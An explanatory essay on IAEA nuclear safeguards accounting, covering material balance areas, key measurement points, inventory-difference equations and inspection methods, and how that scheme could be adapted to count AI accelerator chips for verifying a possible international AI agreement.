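# Material balance areas and key measurement points as a design for AI chip accounting zones

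## What material balance areas and key measurement points are

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out nuclear safeguards, which are checks that a country has not turned civil nuclear material into weapons. Most countries accept them under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Much of the work is bookkeeping. Plant operators record how much uranium or plutonium they hold, their governments report the figures to the IAEA, and inspectors compare the figures with what they find on site. The accounts are kept by material balance area (MBA), a bounded space with its own stock, receipts, shipments and balance. Key measurement points (KMPs) are the agreed places inside each area and at its edges where someone weighs, samples or counts the material. The same scheme could in principle serve for AI accelerators, the packaged chips, such as data center GPUs, used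 to train and run AI models.

The IAEA's model agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), sets the rules, and specialists usually cite it as INFCIRC/153. Under it, the IAEA keeps one unified inventory of all the safeguarded material in a state. Using only this national account would be simpler, but it would not show where material was lost. Suppose a country's books list 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium at three sites and a count finds 990. The missing 10 kilograms could have left any of the sites or disappeared in transit between them. Discrepancies can also cancel out in a national total. If one site is 10 kilograms short and another holds 10 more than its books show, the total still matches the books.

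The model agreement therefore requires inspectors to reach a separate conclusion for each material balance area, stating how much material is unaccounted for over a given period and how accurate that figure is. States accept these terms individually, as Iran did in an agreement that entered into force in May 1974. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974) repeats the model's definitions almost unchanged, and Article 32 requires Iran to base its national accounts on a structure of material balance areas.

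### The two tests for an area

An area, in or outside a nuclear facility, qualifies as a material balance area if it passes two tests:

- It must be possible to determine the quantity of nuclear material in each transfer into or out of the area.
- It must be possible to determine the physical inventory inside the area when necessary, in accordance with specified procedures.

Both tests concern what people can find out, and a space can fail either one. A warehouse with an unwatched back door fails the first, because material could leave without anyone knowing how much. A process line fails the second if nobody can empty it or measure or estimate what it holds. Because the second test applies only "when necessary", the operator does not need to know the exact stock at every moment, but must be able to establish it when drawing up a balance.

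The definition does not tie a material balance area to a building or a company. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), most facilities form a single area, but large and complicated plants may need more than one (a fuel fabrication plant might have three). A state can also group many small holders of nuclear material into one "catch-all" area, in which each location often serves as a key measurement point.

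### Flow points and inventory points

Under the model agreement, a key measurement point is any place where nuclear material is in a form that can be measured to establish how much is moving or how much is in stock. Uranium is easier to measure in a drum on a scale than spread through pipes and tanks, so designers of an accounting system look for the stages of a process where the material is easiest to measure.

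A flow point is a place for recording transfers, typically an input or output of an area, including the place where the operator measures waste before discarding it. An inventory point is a place for recording stock, typically a storage area. To work out the balance, the accountant uses the flow records to calculate what should be in the area and compares that with the stock recorded at the inventory points.

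The state and the IAEA agree on both sets of points for each plant and record them in a document called the facility attachment. In the IAEA's reporting format, each batch of material carries the code of the flow or inventory point at which it entered the account, so an analyst in Vienna can trace a figure to a particular door or storeroom.

The choice of points also determines where inspectors may go on routine visits. Key measurement points are one kind of "strategic point", a category that can also include places where inspectors rely on seals and cameras. Under the IAEA model agreement, routine inspectors have access only to the records and to the strategic points on the agreed list.

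### The balance equation

Two figures for the same stock meet in the balance. The book inventory is what the records imply should be present: the last physical inventory, plus all recorded increases since then, minus all recorded decreases. The physical inventory is what the operator finds on measuring or counting the area. In its glossary of safeguards terms, the IAEA (2022) writes the comparison as

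MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X the sum of increases, Y the sum of decreases and PE the physical inventory at the end. The bracket is the book inventory. MUF stands for material unaccounted for, the IAEA's name for the inventory difference. An illustrative balance for one area, with invented numbers, looks like this:

| Entry | Symbol | Kilograms of natural uranium |
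|---|---|---|
| Opening physical inventory | PB | 400 |
| Increases | X | 150 |
| Decreases | Y | 120 |
| Closing physical inventory | PE | 428 |
| Inventory difference | MUF | 2 |

The book inventory is 400 + 150 − 120 = 430 kilograms. The operator counts 428, so 2 kilograms are unaccounted for. The difference is positive when the operator finds less than the book inventory and negative when the operator finds more.

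How worrying those 2 kilograms are depends on the form of the material. The IAEA's handbook makes a comparison with money: a cashier can count a till exactly because each banknote has its value written on it, but people can only estimate the uranium in a drum of oxide, with a known uncertainty. Where a plant handles material in bulk, as powder, liquid or gas, a difference of zero would be a coincidence. The IAEA glossary lists the expected uncertainty in closing a balance, as a relative standard deviation, from 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment plants to 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing. Where the material stays in intact items, such as the fuel assemblies at most reactors, the expected difference is zero, and any other result points to a problem to investigate, perhaps a mistake in the accounts.

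Packaged chips, like banknotes, can be counted exactly. If the table above listed accelerators instead of kilograms, a difference of 2 would mean two missing chips or two faulty entries, and measurement error could not explain it. However, the IAEA treats MUF only as an estimate of the quantity that might have been available for diversion, not as a sign in itself that diversion has occurred.

Each balance covers the time between two physical inventories, and the closing inventory of one period becomes the opening inventory of the next. Every balance therefore starts from a fresh count, so old bookkeeping errors do not accumulate in it. Changes on the day of an inventory are treated as having happened before it. Without a cut-off rule like this, material shipped at noon that day could be included in both the shipments and the count, or in neither.

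### Batches, inventory changes and listings

The operator accounts for material in batches, not gram by gram. A batch is a portion of material that the operator handles as one unit for accounting purposes at a key measurement point, and whose composition and quantity are defined by a single set of specifications or measurements. It may be bulk material, a group of separate items or one item. Twenty drums filled from the same mix could make one batch, while a drum of different enrichment (the share of the fissile isotopes in uranium) would belong to a different batch. Two batches in the same area cannot have the same identifier at the same time.

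An inventory change is an increase or decrease in an area's material, expressed in batches. Increases include imports, receipts from other areas in the country, and plutonium produced in a reactor. Decreases include exports, shipments to other areas, measured discards, and material consumed by nuclear reactions. The model agreement also lists "other loss" as a decrease, with accidental loss and theft as examples. When an operator discovers a theft and records it, the book inventory falls by the stolen amount and again matches the material present. The inventory difference reflects only what nobody has recorded, so a verifying body has to examine the declared losses as closely as the difference itself.

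The physical inventory listing records the result of a count, with an entry for each batch present and the inventory point where the operator found it. If the area is empty on the day of the count, the operator still files a "null" listing so that no one mistakes an empty area for a missing report.

The state sends the IAEA inventory change reports within 30 days after the end of the month in which the changes occurred. It sends the material balance report, with the physical inventory listing attached, within 30 days after the physical inventory. Between physical inventories, the book inventory is the only running figure, and its accuracy depends on the flow records.

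### What the boundary does to reporting

A state must report an inventory change to the IAEA when material crosses the boundary of a material balance area, but not when material moves within the area. Inspectors can still examine the operator's own records.

There are exceptions for events that alter the material without moving it across the area's boundary. The state must report nuclear transformations, such as the production of plutonium in reactor fuel, and changes of category, as when blending moves uranium from one enrichment class to another. It must also report changes in the structure or name of a batch, which the IAEA calls rebatching. A rebatching entry lowers one batch and raises another by the same amount, so the area's total does not change. In all these cases, the old entry no longer describes the material, and a later count could not be matched to it.

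The boundaries between areas therefore determine how much detail an outsider gets. If a store and the workshop next to it form one area, moving a drum from one to the other generates no report. If they are separate areas, the same move produces a decrease in one account and an increase in the other. More areas mean more paperwork and more disclosure about how the plant runs, but they narrow the search when something goes missing.

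When material moves between areas, the change report lists both the sending and the receiving area. The receiver first records the shipper's figure. If its own measurement differs, it reports the gap separately as a shipper/receiver difference. In the IAEA glossary's example, the shipper's value for a drum of uranium dioxide is 100 kilograms and the receiver measures 95, so the shipper/receiver difference is 5 kilograms.

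This rule makes the local accounts add up. Because sender and receiver book the same number, transfers within the country cancel when the balances are summed, and the following holds by simple arithmetic, provided that all areas count on the same day with nothing in transit:

National shortfall = sum of the inventory differences + sum of the shipper/receiver differences

The 10 kilograms missing from the three imaginary sites might now turn out to be 7 kilograms lost inside the second site and 3 lost on the way to the third. The national figure is the sum of these local figures, which can't be recovered from the total alone.

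### Why anyone would count chips this way

If governments agreed to limit some kinds of AI development, they would need a way to check one another's compliance. Counting chips could help, because the most compute-intensive training relies on thousands of highly specialized ones. No international accounting regime for these chips appears to exist, and the closest proposals have not been implemented.

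Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sketches what such a regime might involve, borrowing mostly from nuclear practice. He calls it a hypothetical implementation and "not a policy suggestion". States would have three duties. First, they would ensure that cutting-edge AI chips on their territory have certain design features, including a unique identifier. Second, they would keep an international organization informed of the existence, location, specifications and identifiers of those chips and of the machines that make them. Third, they would keep data-center-quality chips only in production facilities, data centers, storage facilities and elimination facilities, which destroy chips at the end of their lives. Chips could be elsewhere only in transit between these facilities, and for a limited time.

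Only the third duty resembles a system of areas. Every chip has a declared location on a closed list of permitted places, and a chip found anywhere else is in itself a violation. At fabs, the plants that make the chips, Baker suggests instruments on the production machines and continuous monitoring of the exits. At data centers and storage sites, inspectors would pick identifiers at random from the declared list and ask the operator to produce those chips. To prevent an operator from claiming that a requested chip had just shipped, he suggests a minimum holding period between receipt and dispatch. Video surveillance would cover chips in transit.

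Baker relies here on the nuclear record. He found no case of a state attempting to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, but the same safeguards repeatedly failed to detect facilities that states had never declared. Accounting at declared sites does not reveal undeclared ones, so his sketch also includes satellites, procurement monitoring, human sources and inspections of suspect sites.

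Random checks need not be impossibly numerous. Baker puts the number of chips to examine each year at

F × log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

where F is how many times a year the examination takes place, p the desired chance of catching a violation, M the number of chips that a serious violation would need and N the number of chips in the pool. For a 90 percent chance, a pool of 2.5 billion chips and a violation needing 10,000 to 100,000 of them, he arrives at 58,000 to 580,000 examinations a year. He describes these as extremely rough approximations. The pool is deliberately far larger than chip production at the time he wrote.

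A sample of this kind can show whether many chips are missing nationally or globally. As for where they went missing, Baker expects that violations "would be tied to a specific facility (or vehicle)", its owner and its host state, at least once security requirements along the supply chain make discreet theft harder. This is partly plausible, because an identifier that an operator cannot match to a chip leads back to the chip's last declared location. But the identifier does not establish whether the chip disappeared there, on the truck, or at a previous owner who shipped an empty box, unless both parties to each handover checked what changed hands. A list of identifiers also gives no information about chips that were never added to it.

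Nuclear safeguards address both difficulties by measuring transfers at flow points on the boundaries and periodically counting the material inside. Baker's sketch names the permitted kinds of place and the inspections for each, but it does not divide them into areas with separate balances. An accounting zone, the chip counterpart of a material balance area, is extrapolated from the safeguards definitions. As with a material balance area, someone would have to be able to determine how many chips are in every transfer across the zone's boundary and count the chips inside when a balance is due.

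## How nuclear plants are divided into accounting areas

The two tests for a material balance area allow many ways to divide a plant. A fuel plant with good scales at every door could pass them as one area, three or ten. Operators usually propose a division and the national authority approves it. The state and the IAEA then agree on the areas for international reporting, which the state may subdivide for its own purposes.

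### Criteria for drawing the boundaries

The IAEA's accounting handbook gives first priority to a requirement that flow and inventory points can be chosen to capture all material in the area and all material that enters or leaves it. In effect, the measurement points determine where the boundary goes. A line across an open floor can work as a boundary if everything that crosses it is weighed, but a wall is a poor one if material passes through it in a pipe that nobody can meter.

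The handbook lists four further factors. The authority has to consider whether the state and the IAEA have already agreed on measurement points at the plant, and where these are. It also has to consider the scope for containment and surveillance, which means using walls, seals and cameras to show whether anything moved unrecorded between counts. A store with one door, for example, is easier to watch than one with six. The last two factors are how accurate the measurements must be and whether the accounts will cover separate items or bulk material.

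Commercial secrecy can also affect where an area's boundaries lie. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019) notes that under the model agreement a state may establish a special area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. Inspectors can then concentrate on what enters and leaves that step.

Most facilities need only one area, because none of these criteria requires many and the inventory points within one area already show where the material is. Large manufacturing and reprocessing plants are exceptions because they often need internal controls that a single area cannot support.

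The IAEA does not count a laboratory as a facility if it customarily uses one effective kilogram of nuclear material or less (the unit weights material by type and enrichment). Small holders like these can share a catch-all area because a separate balance for each would add many reports without protecting much material, but the shared area still has to pass both tests.

### Items and bulk material

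Where the boundaries go depends heavily on whether a plant handles nuclear material as items or in bulk. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Fuel Fabrication Plants* (2017) describes an item facility as one where all the nuclear material stays inside discrete objects not designed to be opened. At a bulk facility, staff can combine or split the contents of containers and change the material's chemical or physical form.

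Accounting at an item facility may require little more than counting objects and reading their identifiers. Shipper/receiver differences do not normally arise at power reactors, because the accounts for most reactor fuel use the shipper's figures. Bulk material takes more work because inspectors weigh containers, take samples and send some of the samples to a laboratory.

Counting has a weakness of its own. It establishes how many objects are present but not what they contain, and an operator could remove a fuel assembly and leave a dummy with the same serial number. The IAEA therefore designs its measurements to detect three degrees of falsification:

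- A gross defect means that all or most of the declared material is missing, as when an empty container replaces a full one.
- A partial defect means that some fraction is missing, as when someone has taken individual fuel pins out of an assembly.
- A bias defect means that only a small fraction is missing, as when someone repeatedly removes a little material from a flow.

A handheld radiation detector can reveal an empty container. Inspectors verify the total uranium-235 in a fuel assembly by using a neutron detector that fits around it like a collar and measuring the length that contains fuel. Finding a bias defect generally takes laboratory analysis. Dummies could also fool anyone who counted AI accelerators only by the serial numbers on their casings.

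Some nuclear material is hard to classify as either separate items or bulk material. Argonne National Laboratory's *Safeguards Considerations for Coated Particle Fuel Fabrication Facilities* (2022) examines plants that make fuel pebbles, graphite balls containing tiny coated grains of uranium. Pebbles have no serial numbers, and the core of one Chinese reactor design holds 420,000 of them. When Argonne published its report, the IAEA had not settled whether to treat each pebble as an item or the contents of a drum as bulk material. Manufacturers declared pebbles by the drum, and inspectors checked the declarations by weighing selected drums. The choice between counting and weighing depends partly on how many objects there are and whether anyone can tell them apart.

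### A fuel fabrication plant in three areas

A plant that makes uranium fuel for power reactors takes in items, turns them into bulk material and sends out items again. The uranium typically arrives as uranium hexafluoride in cylinders that can each hold more than 10,000 kilograms. The plant heats a cylinder to turn the contents into gas, converts the gas to uranium dioxide powder and presses the powder into pellets about a centimeter across. It then bakes and grinds the pellets, loads them into metal tubes to form fuel rods and puts the rods together into assemblies.

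The IAEA design guide describes a layout, used at some fuel plants, that follows these changes of form. A feed store holds the incoming containers as items, a process area handles the loose material, and a product store holds the finished fuel as items. The guide shows six key measurement points for this layout:

| Point | What the plant records there |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receipt of feed material, and its shipment if necessary |
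| 2 | Transfer from the feed store to the process area |
| 3 | Transfer from the process area to the product store |
| 4 | Shipment of the product, generally fuel assemblies |
| 5 | Receipt and shipment of high-grade nuclear material, if necessary |
| 6 | Transfer and shipment of solid waste and analytical samples |

All six points record movements of material. Points 1 to 4 follow the main route through the plant, and points 5 and 6 cover material that takes another route. Without point 6, for example, uranium could leave in a waste drum or a laboratory sample, and the operator would find a shortage with no recorded cause. The guide places other measurement points in the storage areas to measure the stock.

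The two stores are fairly easy to account for, because staff can count the containers and read their labels. The process area is harder because the flow through it over a balance period often exceeds the amount inside at any one time, and the uranium keeps changing form. Some becomes scrap, which is worth recovering, or waste, which is not. An operator may store some of the waste as "retained waste", which is outside the area's inventory. Some uranium also stays behind as hold-up, the deposits that collect in equipment, pipes and filters.

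Hold-up is difficult to measure. Plants that make fuel of different enrichments often clean out the equipment between production runs, and poor cleaning can leave uranium that distorts the inventory. The IAEA advises designers to use smooth internal surfaces and avoid sharp bends, so that less material sticks. It also recommends physical barriers between the areas that handle bulk material and those that handle items.

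### What separate accounts reveal

The IAEA handbook gives two reasons for dividing a fuel plant into three areas. One is to separate shipper/receiver differences from process losses. Invented figures for one year illustrate how this works.

A supplier declares that its cylinders contain 100,000 kilograms of uranium, but the plant weighs the contents at 99,940 kilograms. The feed store books the supplier's figure and then a shipper/receiver difference of 60 kilograms, dated to the day when the plant established its own figure and not to the day of delivery. The feed store then passes 99,940 kilograms to the process area. For simplicity, both stores begin and end the year empty. The process area's account looks like this:

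| Entry | Kilograms of uranium |
|---|---|
| Opening physical inventory | 2,000 |
| Received from the feed store | 99,940 |
| Product sent out | 99,100 |
| Scrap and waste sent out | 780 |
| Book inventory | 2,060 |
| Closing physical inventory | 2,010 |
| Inventory difference | 50 |

The separate accounts show a 60-kilogram disagreement with the supplier and a 50-kilogram difference inside the process. If the whole plant had one account and recorded the delivery at the supplier's uncorrected figure of 100,000 kilograms, the book inventory would be 2,000 + 100,000 − 99,100 − 780 = 2,120 kilograms. The plant would still hold 2,010 kilograms, so the account would show a single difference of 110 kilograms.

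That figure is arithmetically correct but doesn't help an investigator much. To explain the 60 kilograms, an investigator would compare the two companies' scales and check the emptied cylinders for leftover uranium, while explaining the 50 kilograms would mean searching the pipes, filters and waste records. Errors can also cancel out within a plant, as they can in a national total. If the supplier had declared 50 kilograms too little and the process had still lost 50, the single account would have shown no difference.

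Neither 50 nor 110 kilograms would suggest theft by itself. These amounts are about 0.05 and 0.11 percent of the uranium that passed through the plant, both within the measurement uncertainty that the IAEA expects at bulk plants. A series of balances is more informative, because random errors should vary in direction from year to year. A shortfall that keeps recurring therefore suggests a biased instrument or a diversion. The IAEA looks for such trends in both kinds of difference, which it can do only if the accounts record them separately.

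The other reason for three areas is that large stores can mask a small loss in the process. Suppose the two stores hold 300,000 kilograms between them all year instead of being empty. The missing 50 kilograms are about 2.4 percent of the 2,060 kilograms that should be in the process area, but less than 0.02 percent of the 302,060 kilograms that should be in the plant.

A small weighing error in the stores can then hide the loss. If staff reweighed the stored material on a scale that read 0.05 percent high, the stores would appear to have gained 150 kilograms. Even with the supplier's figure corrected, a plant-wide account would show a surplus of 100 kilograms instead of a shortage of 50. With separate areas, the error would appear in the stores account, and the process account would still show 50 kilograms missing. A count of the containers would show that nothing had been added to the stores.

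### Fewer areas or more

A plant can separate the two kinds of difference without three areas. The IAEA guide's alternative is a single area with enough measurement points to account for both flow and inventory. In the example, the plant would weigh the cylinders at the receipt point, record the 60-kilogram difference there, and report the remaining 50 kilograms as its inventory difference. The two would combine into a 110-kilogram difference only if nobody corrected the supplier's figure.

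One drawback of the single area is that the IAEA no longer receives reports of transfers from the feed store to the process line. Another is that the stores and the process share one official balance, so anyone looking for a small process loss has to use the inventory point records to separate the material in the stores from the material in the process.

Argonne designed a model plant for ordinary oxide fuel with four accounting areas. One area covers uranium conversion and pellet making, and another covers the assembly of rods and bundles. The plant has 13 measurement points, nine for flow and four for inventory. Finished pellets are a convenient place for a boundary because they come off the line in trays or cans that staff can inspect before anyone loads the pellets into rods.

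For a plant making fuel pebbles, Argonne merged the two processing areas into one, which left three areas and nine measurement points. Argonne reasoned that pebble-making is one continuous process, and that too many areas, with the measurement points and surveillance they need, would interrupt production. The comparison suggests that boundaries should go where material already comes to rest in a form that someone can count or weigh.

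### Reactors, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants

A power reactor normally needs only one accounting area. Fuel arrives in assemblies, spends some years in the core, and then goes to a cooling pond. Inspectors can count the assemblies in the fresh-fuel store and the pond. The uranium and plutonium content of each assembly changes during operation. The operator calculates these changes, using procedures that the national authority approves, rather than opening the fuel to measure them.

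An enrichment plant, by contrast, handles uranium in bulk. It takes in uranium hexafluoride and separates it into a product with more uranium-235 and a residue, called tails, with less. The IAEA suggests four possible areas:

- receipt and shipment
- material in process
- analysis, weighing and sampling
- waste and other material

This layout separates problems in the process from problems in shipping and receiving. Unlike the fuel plant's layout, it does not necessarily separate incoming from outgoing stock, because the storage area for receipts and shipments usually holds both feed and tails cylinders, and sometimes product cylinders too. The plant needs two balances, one for total uranium and one for uranium-235, because it could misreport the enrichment while still reporting the correct total weight.

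Once an enrichment plant is running stably, stopping it to count its contents is uneconomic. Inspectors may instead watch staff replace the cylinders connected to the process with ones the inspectors have already verified, then check the removed cylinders while the plant keeps running. The amount of material inside the process is small compared with the flow during a balance period, so the IAEA concentrates on verifying the feed, product and tails.

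Reprocessing plants chemically separate plutonium and uranium from spent reactor fuel. The IAEA's guide to their design also gives an example with four areas. The area for spent-fuel receipts includes the "head end", where the plant prepares the fuel for chemical separation. This area's account records the difference between the reactor's figure for the material and the plant's own, which can be large because the reactor's figure is calculated. The main process area covers the changes in chemical form and composition. Waste has its own area because its routes, treatment and storage can be difficult to account for. A separate product area keeps differences between the plant's figures and its customers' apart from everything else in the plant.

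A more complex plant could have further areas for converting uranium, plutonium or a mixture of the two. These enrichment and reprocessing layouts are general examples, and the state and the IAEA negotiate the actual layout of accounting areas at each plant.

A large bulk plant is hard to account for even when it is divided well. Measurement uncertainty tends to be a percentage of the amount measured, perhaps 1 to 2 percent where the plant relies on samples. At 1 percent, the uncertainty is 5 kilograms on a flow of 500 kilograms and 50 kilograms on a flow of 5,000. More boundaries would show more precisely where the uncertainty arises, but they would not make the scales or samples more accurate. The IAEA therefore suggests that large plants might add other measures, such as process monitoring and unannounced inspections, instead of just measuring more often.

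### How inspectors check the points

The operator records the figures at the measurement points, and inspectors need ways to test them without being at the plant every day. They usually verify the whole physical inventory of a fuel plant once a year. Between these checks, they can use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has disturbed material they have already verified, and random inspections to test new entries in the accounts.

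A seal shows whether someone has opened a door or container since an inspector closed it, but unlike a lock, it does not keep anyone out. Argonne distinguishes passive seals, such as adhesive strips, from active seals, which use electrical power. A passive seal can show only that someone gained access between two inspections, while an active seal can record the exact time and set off an alarm. Both kinds need a unique identity, because otherwise an operator could break a seal and attach an identical one.

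Seals reduce repeated measurement. If an inspector has already measured a group of fuel assemblies and finds the seal intact, they may not need to measure the group again. The IAEA calls this maintaining continuity of knowledge. It advises designers to lay out product stores so that inspectors can seal each new group of assemblies without disturbing the groups already sealed.

The protection depends on the structure as well as the seal. If a door's hinges are exposed, someone could remove the door without touching the seal. The IAEA therefore recommends hinges that nobody can reach from outside, fixings that form part of the original structure, and as few openings as possible.

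Cameras are useful where people pass too often for a seal to be practical. They need reliable lighting at all hours and a view that cranes or other equipment cannot block, and the IAEA encloses them in housings that reveal tampering. In a dual system, at least two devices cover every credible route for removing material, and no single failure or act of tampering can defeat them all. Seals and cameras support the claim that an earlier measurement still holds, but they do not measure how much material is present, so they cannot detect a mistake in that measurement.

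For new receipts at plants handling natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium, the IAEA commonly uses inspections at short notice on randomly chosen dates. The notice might be 24 hours, while for an unannounced inspection the state has none before the inspectors arrive. These visits work best with mailbox declarations. The operator enters each day's receipts, shipments and processing in a place that the IAEA controls, which may be a container on site or an email address. The procedure has four steps:

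1. The operator declares a cylinder soon after receiving, filling or disconnecting it, typically within a day, and cannot withdraw the entry.
2. The cylinder stays in an agreed place for an agreed time.
3. Inspectors may arrive during that time, on a date that the operator could not predict.
4. They choose cylinders from the declarations and check them by weighing, radiation measurements or sampling.

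The method depends on all of these steps. If operators could change an entry after hearing of an inspection, they could correct a false figure before anyone checked it. If they could use or ship a cylinder immediately, they could claim that it was already gone. Baker's proposed minimum holding period for chips would prevent the same excuse. If inspections followed a fixed timetable, operators could falsify entries whenever no visit was due.

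At enrichment plants, the IAEA aims to have the entire flow available for verification and to verify at least 20 percent of it, selected at random. Even this share can be a strong deterrent. Suppose an operator falsifies ten cylinders, each has an independent one-in-five chance of being selected, and a check always exposes the falsification. The chance that none of the ten is selected is 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11 percent. In practice the chances are not fully independent, because inspectors can select only from the cylinders present on the day they visit. An operator who falsified all ten within one holding period would therefore have a better than 11 percent chance of escaping detection.

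Inspectors compare the shipper's records with the receiver's to find deliveries that the operator never declared, because random checks of declared cylinders cannot find them. If a supplier reports sending 20 cylinders and the plant reports receiving 19, one of them has to explain the difference. The same comparison can expose a false claim that material has left the plant.

Because each plant has its own account, an operator can also hide a shortage by borrowing containers from another plant for the day of an inspection and returning them afterwards. Both plants then appear to hold their full stock. The IAEA guide lists simultaneous inspections as one response, since they prevent the same container from being counted at both plants. Random inspections are another, because the plant may not have time to borrow material before the inspectors arrive.

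## Deciding what counts as one chip, and where accounting starts and ends

Accountants at a nuclear fuel plant can express the uranium in kilograms whatever form it takes. Chip production has no such constant unit, so the number of "chips" can double or halve without anyone adding or removing anything. A fab prints many dies on one wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A packaging plant may then join two dies in one package, and a server builder may put several packages on one module.

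Counting dies instead of packages changes how much NVIDIA's sales appear to have grown. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared sales of two generations of accelerator to the top four cloud providers. According to Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025), these providers had bought 1.3 million Hopper GPUs in 2024 and, so far in 2025, 1.8 million Blackwell packages containing 3.6 million dies. Since a Hopper GPU has one die, the increase was 38 percent in packages and 177 percent in dies.

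NVIDIA has also changed the unit in a product's name, first calling its Vera Rubin rack NVL144, after the number of GPU dies inside, and later NVL72, after the number of packages (CRN Asia, *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, 2026). If the shipper counted dies and the customer counted packages, their books would differ by 72 per rack even though nothing was missing.

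### Choosing the unit

The Rubin GPU, which NVIDIA launched in 2026, is an accelerator with two dies joined in one package by a high-speed link. Each die is about as large as manufacturing equipment can print in one exposure. Two of these packages and a Vera CPU make up a board called the Vera Rubin Superchip, according to Wccftech. The full rack has 72 GPU packages and 36 CPUs, or 36 boards and 144 GPU dies.

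No published proposal appears to settle which of these levels an accountant should count. The comparison below is based on how well counting at each level would support the two tests for a material balance area.

| Unit | Counting | Identifying | Splitting | Hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer | Easy | Lot and wafer number | Yields dozens of dies, and not all of them work | Fairly easy, and one wafer holds many accelerators' worth of dies |
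| Die | Needs a machine or careful handling | Electronic identifier, if the maker includes one | Impossible without ruining it | Very easy |
| Package | Easy until a cooler covers it | Outer marking, plus any identifiers inside | Difficult without ruining the dies | Easy |
| Module | Easy | Serial number on the board | A skilled technician can remove packages | Harder, because of its size |
| Server | Very easy | Serial number on the case | Staff can take modules out | Hard to hide, but its contents are out of sight |

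The server is the easiest unit to count but the least reliable, because a server with two modules missing looks the same from outside as a full one. A die cannot be divided and still work, but it is small, and nobody can see it inside a finished package. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* puts each Blackwell die at somewhat over 800 square millimeters, or about 28 millimeters per side, so a standard 300-millimeter wafer has room for fewer than 90.

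A workable system would change the unit where the product itself changes:

- The fab counts wafers until wafer test, when a machine probes each die electrically.
- The fab and the packaging plant count dies from wafer test until the dies go into packages.
- Everyone counts packages from final test onward, when the packaging plant checks the finished product.

Modules and servers are then containers. The records list the packages in each one, and the balance is still counted in packages, so a board with two Rubin GPUs never counts the same as a board with one.

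Each change of unit needs an entry that accounts for every piece. In an invented example, a packaging plant takes 2,000 Rubin dies from its store and completes 980 packages, which contain 1,960 dies. If the plant can also show 30 broken dies and 10 unused ones, the entry balances. This entry resembles a rebatching entry in nuclear accounts, except that the count changes as well as the name. Part names can help distinguish dies from packages. For Blackwell, TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 Processor Floorplan Analysis* gives the die as GB102 and the package as GB100.

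Totals alone would not reveal that someone had swapped good dies for defective ones. The packaging plant would therefore record which two dies went into each package, and the server builder would record which packages went onto each module. If the same die identifier appeared in two packages, at least one record would be false. If someone stole a module, investigators would know which packages and dies to look for.

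These links break if each new owner gives the goods a new identifier. For international transfers of nuclear material, the IAEA prefers that the receiving state keep the batch identity that the shipping state reported. Buyers of chips could likewise keep the manufacturer's package identifier.

### Counting by model

Accelerators differ widely in computing power, so accounts could use a common measure such as H100-equivalents, which expresses every chip as a number of NVIDIA H100s. However, a balance in that measure can come out at zero even after someone has swapped the chips.

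In an example with invented quantities, a data center's books list 1,000 H100s and 200 Blackwell GPUs. Each Blackwell counts as five H100s, a rate based on the "up to 5x" that Wccftech reported when NVIDIA announced Blackwell. The operator secretly removes 100 Blackwells and brings in 500 H100s that were never in the accounts.

| Model | Book inventory | Physical inventory | Inventory difference | Book, in H100-equivalents | Physical, in H100-equivalents |
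|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,000 | 1,500 | −500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Blackwell | 200 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Total | | | | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The totals match, although 100 of the newer chips are gone and 500 chips of unknown origin have appeared. Counting each model separately reveals both changes. Counting all accelerators together, regardless of model, would fail in a different case, when the operator replaces 100 Blackwells with 100 H100s.

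The conversion rate also depends on which workload the verifying body chooses. According to NVIDIA figures reported by CRN Asia, Rubin is 5 times as fast as Blackwell at inference (running a trained model) but 3.5 times as fast at training. A thousand Rubin GPUs would therefore count as either 5,000 or 3,500 Blackwells. If the verifying body switched rates, its books would show a large gain or loss even though no chip had moved. It is safer to balance the chip counts first, then calculate computing power from them and state the rate used.

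Nuclear accountants do much the same. The IAEA model agreement requires records to show uranium, thorium and plutonium separately in each batch. It combines uranium of different enrichments into one weighted figure to apply a limit on how much a state may exempt from safeguards. The formula multiplies the weight by the enrichment for uranium at 20 percent or more, and by five times the square of the enrichment for enriched uranium below 20 percent. A hundred kilograms at 20 percent therefore count as 20 kilograms, while a hundred at 4 percent count as 0.8 kilograms (100 × 5 × 0.04²). The records still show the underlying weights and enrichments.

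The IAEA and a state can agree to keep a single "unified" account for all categories of uranium at some types of facility. Chip accounts could similarly use one line for versions of a model that differ only in ways that don't matter to the chip agreement. Versions with different speeds or amounts of memory would usually need separate lines.

### Identifying individual chips

Counting chips by model is not enough to tell whether a chip on the shelf is the same one that was there last year. That requires each chip to have an identifier that is hard to change.

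Someone can replace a printed serial number because it is on a label or casing. Counterfeiters already erase the ink markings on cheap chips and re-mark them as better ones, according to IEEE-USA InSight, a publication for American electrical engineers. One Florida firm sold more than $15 million of re-marked chips to the US Defense Department.

An electronic chip ID (ECID) is a number stored in the silicon. It can give the manufacturing location, the wafer number and the die's position on that wafer, a combination that no other die should share. The maker can add other fields, such as the highest speed at which the chip passed its tests. Naci Cankaya explains in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that the manufacturer writes the number during wafer test by blowing one-time fuses, before the die leaves the fab.

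An inspector reads the number through the chip's test access port, often called JTAG. According to ASSET InterTech, the port has four dedicated pins and an optional fifth. The inspector's device sends in an instruction one bit at a time to select the register that holds the number, then reads the number out the same way. IEEE-USA InSight says the tools cost under $250. The inspector doesn't have to open the chip's package but does need to reach the test pins on the circuit board. In a packed data center, this would probably mean taking the server out of service.

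The same port can also return an IDCODE, which is easy to mistake for an ECID. University of Porto's *Boundary-scan test* describes the IDCODE as a 32-bit code that gives the manufacturer, part number and version. All chips of the same version return the same code, so it can confirm the model but not the individual chip.

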